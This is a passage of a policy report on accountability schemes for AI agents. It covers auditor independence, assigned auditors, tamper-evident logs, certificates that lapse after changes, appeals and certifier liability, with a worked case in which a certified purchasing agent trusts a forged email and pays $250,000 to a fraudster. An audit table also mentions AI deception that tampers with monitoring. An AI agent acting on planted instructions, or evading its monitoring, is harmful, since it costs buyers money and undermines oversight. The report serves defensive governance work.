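| Symantec | Website owners paid Symantec; browser makers funded the policing | Browser makers | Certificates in public logs and the investigation | None that played a part |
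| Bangladesh Accord | Brands, by purchases | Brands against factories, unions against brands | Inspection reports and repairs | Courts that could enforce an arbitration award |
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Member companies | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Official pollution data, but not members' self-assessments | Environmental law, separate from the codes |

Five conditions stand out: enforcers who bear the losses, a credible threat of exclusion, public findings, a regulator that could step in, and a shared fear that one member's failure would hurt the rest. Only the threat of exclusion was present in all four successes and missing from Responsible Care. INPO succeeded without publishing its findings, and the browser makers did so without a regulator. Responsible Care had the shared fear but still did little about pollution.

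This is weak evidence. With five cases and five conditions, many explanations fit, and the four successes were chosen because they succeeded. A random sample of private schemes would probably include others that threatened exclusion and failed. The conditions do overlap with those listed by Andrew King, of the Responsible Care study. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King found that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have impartial checks and can revise their rules. Agent schemes do well on revising rules, since AIUC updates its standard every quarter.

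### Whether the conditions hold for agent makers

The people enforcing the rules for agents mostly don't pay when an agent causes harm. The fire insurers behind UL and the nuclear operators' mutual insurer did pay for the kinds of harm they were trying to prevent. In Bangladesh, the unions represented the people who would die if a building collapsed. AIUC apparently bears little or none of the cost of claims, and other insurers are wary of covering AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* article headlined "Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts". Banks that absorb card fraud losses have a direct stake in safe agents, but only for payments.

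An insurer like the nuclear operators' mutual could in principle fill this gap. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance would reduce harm most if one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covered a few major AI developers against catastrophes. Trout expects this to happen only if a law requires it. Trout works at AIUC, which could gain from compulsory insurance, but AIUC did not fund the research and is not the type of insurer the proposal favours.

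Exclusion is a real threat to small agent makers, which depend on card networks and traffic filters to let their agents through. The largest model developers are harder to exclude, because thousands of other companies' agents run on their models. Symantec was also very large, but its customers could replace a certificate without their visitors noticing, whereas the furniture maker's developer would have to retest its agent after replacing the model. Platforms also exclude agents for reasons other than safety, as Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta suggest.

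Findings about agents are mostly private. AIUC doesn't publish how many applicants fail, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's November assessment. INPO's evaluations were also private, but the NRC's resident inspectors could read them and check the plant themselves. American AI developers have no equivalent inspectors, so INPO's example doesn't justify this secrecy.

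In the United States, an auditor who finds that a company has broken the White House accord can't count on a public authority to act. Europe comes closer to having a regulator that can step in when private oversight fails, although the European Commission has barely begun to use its new powers over general-purpose models.

Agent makers have reason to fear one another's failures. Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous, and the break-ins of 2026 gave people reason to see AI developers that way. But fear can produce a scheme that mainly protects reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. The companies benefited from this whether or not their plants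 had become cleaner.

Competition also makes cooperation harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. Most American electricity companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so one could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, so neither is likely to welcome the other's engineers as inspectors.

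## Safeguards for accountability schemes run by AI vendors

If AI developers won't inspect one another, accountability schemes for AI agents need other safeguards. Failures in other industries suggest eleven. All of them have drawbacks, and some are of little use without the others.

### Keeping advice, testing and insurance apart

Under a rule against self-review, AIUC could not both advise a client and test its agent. If it advised the client, another firm would have to test the agent and decide whether to certify it. That firm would need time to learn the product, which might add $20,000 to the bill. Testers who never help fix agents may also learn less about how they fail.

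Separating insurance from testing is harder to justify, because an insurer that pays the claims has good reason to test strictly. It would make sense to let such an insurer run the tests, but to bar a company that only earns a commission on the policies from running them.

An auditor can be a separate company and still depend on its client. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other fields often consider an auditor's independence threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Auditors of the most advanced models may be unable to stay below that limit because so few companies build such models. Auditors of ordinary agents have many more potential clients, but the limit would also have to cover business referred by a single vendor.

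### Assigning auditors and rechecking their work

Developers can't shop for a lenient auditor if someone else chooses the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment. For AI agents, a neutral body could charge each developer a fixed fee and draw its auditor from a list. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would instead have an independent non-profit run a shared fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money.

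The federal proposal makes the fees opt-in, so a developer that wants a lenient auditor could stay out. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which would be a problem for a federal clearinghouse too.

The pool of auditors is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the most advanced AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. A developer might therefore object to a competent auditor because of its associations. The developer could receive three names and refuse one for a published reason. This would deal with genuine conflicts of interest without giving the developer a free choice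 of auditor.

Random rechecks, in which a second team repeats some of the tests, would catch auditors who skip or invent them. In a scheme with 200 certificates, rechecking 20 a year at $25,000 each would add $2,500 to the cost of each certificate. But agent developers often rent their model from another company, which may retire it before the recheck. The second team would have to finish within weeks, or the developer would need a contract that keeps the old model available.

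Somebody also has to remove bad auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit set up after the Enron scandal to supervise auditors of listed American companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. Bringing AIUC-1 under an existing accreditor such as ANAB would be quicker, but accreditors mostly examine files and might struggle to keep up with a standard that changes every quarter. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests having another auditor repeat the work with the same access, which would reveal more than examining files.

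### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. AVERI promotes outside audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans some pilots but doesn't intend to become an audit firm. The paper sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor can see and for how long. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

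| Level | Typical length | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Deliberate concealment, or practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Problems in systems outside the sample, or long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
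| 4, very high | Continuous | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends Level 1 for all developers of the most advanced models and Level 2 for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible in January, according to the paper. Only from Level 3 must someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, so companies would still pay their own auditors at both of the levels recommended for now.

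These levels apply to companies that develop advanced models, not to firms that build or deploy agents with them. Similar labels could help the furniture maker, who would learn more from "Level 1, three weeks, payments not tested" than from a badge. But a busy buyer might mistake Level 3 for a better grade than Level 1, when the level only shows how thorough the audit was. A company could have a Level 3 audit and very poor safeguards.

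AIUC helps fund AVERI, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), and two of the paper's many contributors work at AIUC. The paper still calls for strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, which AIUC doesn't keep.

### Certificates with public limits

Every badge could link to a public record of the tested configuration, like the one AIUC recommends to banks, with a list of any features the developer left out of testing. The scheme would also publish how many applicants failed and which certificates it withdrew. Publishing this costs little, but a list of untested features could help attackers, and developers may switch to a scheme that discloses less. The scheme could withhold details of unfixed weaknesses for 90 days and still publish the number of failures immediately.

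The certificate should also lapse when the tested conditions no longer hold. Software could compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the agent's configuration does, and compare it with the one on the certificate. If the furniture maker connected the agent to its bank account, the fingerprints would differ and the certificate's status would change to "under review". This works only if the fingerprint covers the buyer's settings as well as the developer's.

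If every change required a full retest at $10,000, a developer that replaced its model every two months would pay $60,000 a year. The developer might also delay an urgent security fix to keep its certificate. A cheaper rule would rerun the automatic tests after each change and require a full test only if the results got worse or the agent gained a new power. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger recertification.

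### Logs and identities outside the vendor's control

A developer can't quietly delete or edit a transcript if a storage company receives a copy of each entry as the agent works. At 5 megabytes per order, 20,000 orders a year would take up 100 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store. Protecting the transcripts costs more, since they may contain prices, passwords and personal data from hundreds of firms, and one break-in could expose them all.

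The developer could keep the transcripts itself and send the storage company only their fingerprints. An investigator could then detect changes to a transcript but couldn't recover one the developer had deleted. In Ruan's design, the hardware that runs the agent signs its records, which would make later tampering easier to detect. With either method, somebody other than the developer should choose the storage company, because the developer could pick one that is slow to release evidence.

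Portable identities would make it easier for an agent's owner to leave a platform. The owner would hold the key to the agent's identity, and the agent's permissions and history would be in an open format that other platforms could read. Each platform would have to pay to support the format, and could still refuse the agent. Owners might also abandon an identity with a bad history and register a new one. Kroehl's system tries to prevent this by linking violations to the operator behind the agent, but this depends on recognising the same operator under a new company name.

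### Records that outsiders can recompute

A signature on a record proves who issued it, but outsiders can check the decision only if they can repeat it. MolTrust's software compares each proposed action with the agent's permission record and signs the result. Anyone with the same record, action and rules can rerun the comparison. If a marketplace turned away the furniture maker's agent for exceeding a limit, the furniture maker could check whether the agent had exceeded it.

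Kroehl proposes a further test, the Combined Evidence Protocol, for groups of organisations that rely on shared admission rules but don't trust one another. On the planned live network, all five of these conditions would have to hold:

- 31 days have passed since the group fixed its thresholds, without a valid veto;
- at least 101 qualified organisations take part;
- they form at least four independent clusters, judged by who endorses whom;
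- no organisation holds more than 10% of the voting weight;
- no cluster holds more than 33%.

The data would go into permanent storage, with fingerprints on several blockchains, so that anyone could repeat the count. Kroehl presents the protocol as a way to check whether an operator followed its own admission rules, but the five conditions measure whether those rules have broad and independent support. An outsider would still need the individual decision and the evidence behind it to check whether a marketplace treated the furniture maker correctly. In June 2026, MolTrust's registry held only dozens of agents, and the protocol could run only as a demonstration on a test network.

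Even a perfect recomputation can't reveal an action that was never recorded or an invoice that was forged before the software processed it. It also can't show that a rule was sensible. If a platform follows published rules that unfairly exclude small developers, recomputation will confirm only that it followed them.

Zero-knowledge proofs would help where the evidence is secret, because they let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. A developer might prove that the model behind a disputed order was the one the auditor had tested, without handing over the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the technique as promising, but it still needs too much computing power to be practical at scale.

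### Votes, appeals and careless certifiers

The people who lose money or work because of an agent rarely have a vote on its rules. A scheme could reserve seats for buyers, trading partners and workers, as the Bangladesh Accord did for unions, and pay their representatives from certification fees. Two full-time representatives with a technical adviser might cost $400,000 a year. Choosing people who could speak for thousands of suppliers would be hard, and the representatives would slow some decisions. To limit the delay, the scheme could let them block only changes that weaken protection and allow urgent security fixes to go ahead.

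A right to appeal would protect a developer whose agent a platform has blocked by mistake. The platform would give a reason, and someone outside the team that made the decision would review it within ten days. Fraudsters would appeal too, so an agent that can move money should stay blocked during the appeal. Victims need the same right when a scheme refuses to suspend a dangerous agent.

Liability would give certifiers a financial reason to be careful, but American law has long limited outsiders' claims against auditors. In the 1931 case *Ultramares v. Touche*, New York's highest court held that accountants were not liable for ordinary carelessness to a lender that had relied on their client's balance sheet. The court feared unlimited claims from people the accountants had never dealt with. Courts have since allowed more of these claims, mostly from people the auditor knew would use the report.

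Suppose a certifier saves $20,000 by not testing how an agent handles forged bank details. Each of the agent's 50 customers then faces an extra 4% chance of losing $250,000, which raises their combined expected losses by $500,000. Skipping the test would stop being worthwhile for the certifier if it had to pay more than 4% of those losses.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors have far less money than developers and might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems if they faced large claims. They might also ask only questions with safe answers. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US agency NTIA, reports one commenter's view that AI audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions where auditors can be liable for false assurance. A narrower rule would make certifiers pay up to ten times their fee, and only if they skipped or faked a required test. A certifier who did the work properly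 but missed a new kind of attack would owe nothing.

### A $250,000 payment to the wrong supplier

In June an employee connects the furniture maker's certified purchasing agent to the company's bank account. In September the agent has to pay $250,000 for a cutting machine, and it receives a forged email saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent sends the money to a company with a name nearly identical to the supplier's, and that company moves the money abroad the next day. The real supplier asks for its money 45 days later.

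Under typical arrangements today, the developer keeps the only transcript and deletes it after 30 days. After that, the furniture maker still has the forged email and the bank's record, but can't establish why the agent trusted the email or whether other customers had reported the same trick. If anyone investigates the developer, it is the developer itself. The furniture maker can stop the agent by cutting off its access to the bank, and the developer can stop it by switching it off. The certifier can withdraw the certificate, but that doesn't stop the agent.

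The furniture maker will probably bear most of the loss. In the United States, a business customer generally can't make its bank refund a transfer it authorised, and the agent used the furniture maker's genuine credentials. Contracts with software suppliers also limit claims. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 capped each side's liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the agent's developer uses the same cap and charges $24,000 a year, the furniture maker can recover at most $24,000 from it and loses at least $226,000. A $5 million liability policy wouldn't raise that cap. The auditor can point out that its tests didn't cover the bank connection.

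With the safeguards in place, the new connection suspends the certificate in June, and the agent can only draft payments until it passes another test. That might prevent the loss, but the agent could pass and the fraud could still succeed.

A storage company has the full transcript, and a reviewer from the pool receives it within two days. Recomputing the agent's permissions doesn't reveal the fraud. Kroehl's sample permission record, for example, would allow a $250,000 payment to a fraudulent company with a trust score of 72. The reviewer has to read the transcript to find that the agent relied on the email and never checked the new account with the supplier. The scheme then blocks the agent from paying new bank accounts for any customer, and the developer can appeal.

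An arbitrator finds that the developer ignored two earlier reports of the same trick, the certifier skipped the required test with forged bank details, and the furniture maker dismissed a warning from its bank. If the arbitrator divides the $250,000 loss 60:20:20, the developer pays $150,000 and the other two bear $50,000 each. This split works only if the developer's contract has a higher liability cap for misdirected payments and the certifier has accepted liability to buyers. A $30,000 investigation would be reasonable here but not for a lost payment of $2,000, where a fixed refund would be cheaper.

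### What buyers can demand now and what needs a regulator

Before it signs a contract, a buyer can ask the developer for:

- the audit report and the latest test results;
- its own copy of every transcript, sent as the agent works;
- notice before the developer changes the model;
- a spending limit in the harness and human approval for new bank details;
- a liability cap that covers the largest payment the agent can make.

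A customer paying $24,000 a year may get only the least expensive items on this list, while a large bank can insist on all of them. Brundage told Kahn that big buyers, insurers and investors could push AI companies towards independent audits. Small buyers would benefit if developers then offered everyone the same terms. Reid and colleagues found that some controls are beyond any single buyer. The furniture maker, for example, can't create a pool of auditors, though it can store its own transcripts.

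Scheme owners could publish failures, separate advice from testing and pay for rechecks without waiting for a law. A regulator would have to require that auditors be assigned, guarantee investigators access to logs and settle who is liable. Accreditation and rechecks should come before any legal duty to buy audits, or careless auditors will get business simply because the law requires audits.

Some American states have begun to introduce safeguards. California's law on registering AI auditors passed its last formal step on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts check whether products meet them, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which promotes this model.

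The audit requirement in Illinois starts on 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this gives developers some time to build their compliance programmes. It also gives the state time to find competent auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the requirement applies to developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers will hire their own auditors. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a developer that skipped a Level 2 audit might save as much as its first fine would cost.

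The revenue threshold protects small firms from audits they couldn't afford. A $300,000 audit would take 15% of the revenue of a company earning $2 million a year, but only 0.06% for one earning $500 million. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. Even a small developer's agent can send $250,000 to the wrong account, so the depth of the audit should depend partly on what the agent can do. An agent that only reads catalogues might need a short automatic test, while one that makes payments would need outside testers. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost the smaller company $2,000 and the larger one $500,000, though the larger company would probably object to subsidising its competitors.

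### How four types of scheme compare

None of the four schemes in the table fully provides any of the safeguards. AIUC-1 represents combined certifiers and insurers, and the Agentic AI Foundation represents industry foundations. The platform column covers marketplaces, payment networks and traffic filters. Self-reports include the reviews that OpenAI and Anthropic invited from METR. "None found" means there is no public evidence of the safeguard, and a dash means the safeguard is outside the scheme's role.

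| Safeguard | Combined certifier and insurer | Platform gatekeeper | Industry foundation | Company self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | No, apart from the outside audit | Partly: only some owners sell agents | Partly: board members sell agents | No |
| Assigned auditors | No, the client chooses | None found | — | No, the company invites reviewers |
| Random rechecks | Partly: AIUC repeats its own tests quarterly | None found | Partly: anyone can test the open code | Partly: METR traced a sample of messages |
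| Outside accreditation | No, AIUC approves the auditors | No, the owner approves agents | — | None found |
| Public scope, failures and withdrawals | Partly: requirements are public, failure rates aren't | Partly: some specifications are open | Partly: specification and decisions are public | Partly: companies can redact evidence |
| Lapse after changes | Partly: 12-month limit and quarterly tests | None found | — | No, reports cover past dates |
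| Logs held by a third party | None found | Partly: signed mandates give banks evidence | — | No, though victims may have their own |
| Portable identities | — | Partly: open formats, separate approvals | Partly: MCP leaves identity out | — |
| Votes for affected people | No, buyers only advise | None found | No, votes depend on dues | None found |
| Appeal | None found | Partly: EU rules cover app stores | No right of appeal to the board | None found |
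| Liability for careless checks | Unclear: insurance contracts are private | Partly: banks absorb some card fraud | None found | Partly: regulators can punish broken promises |
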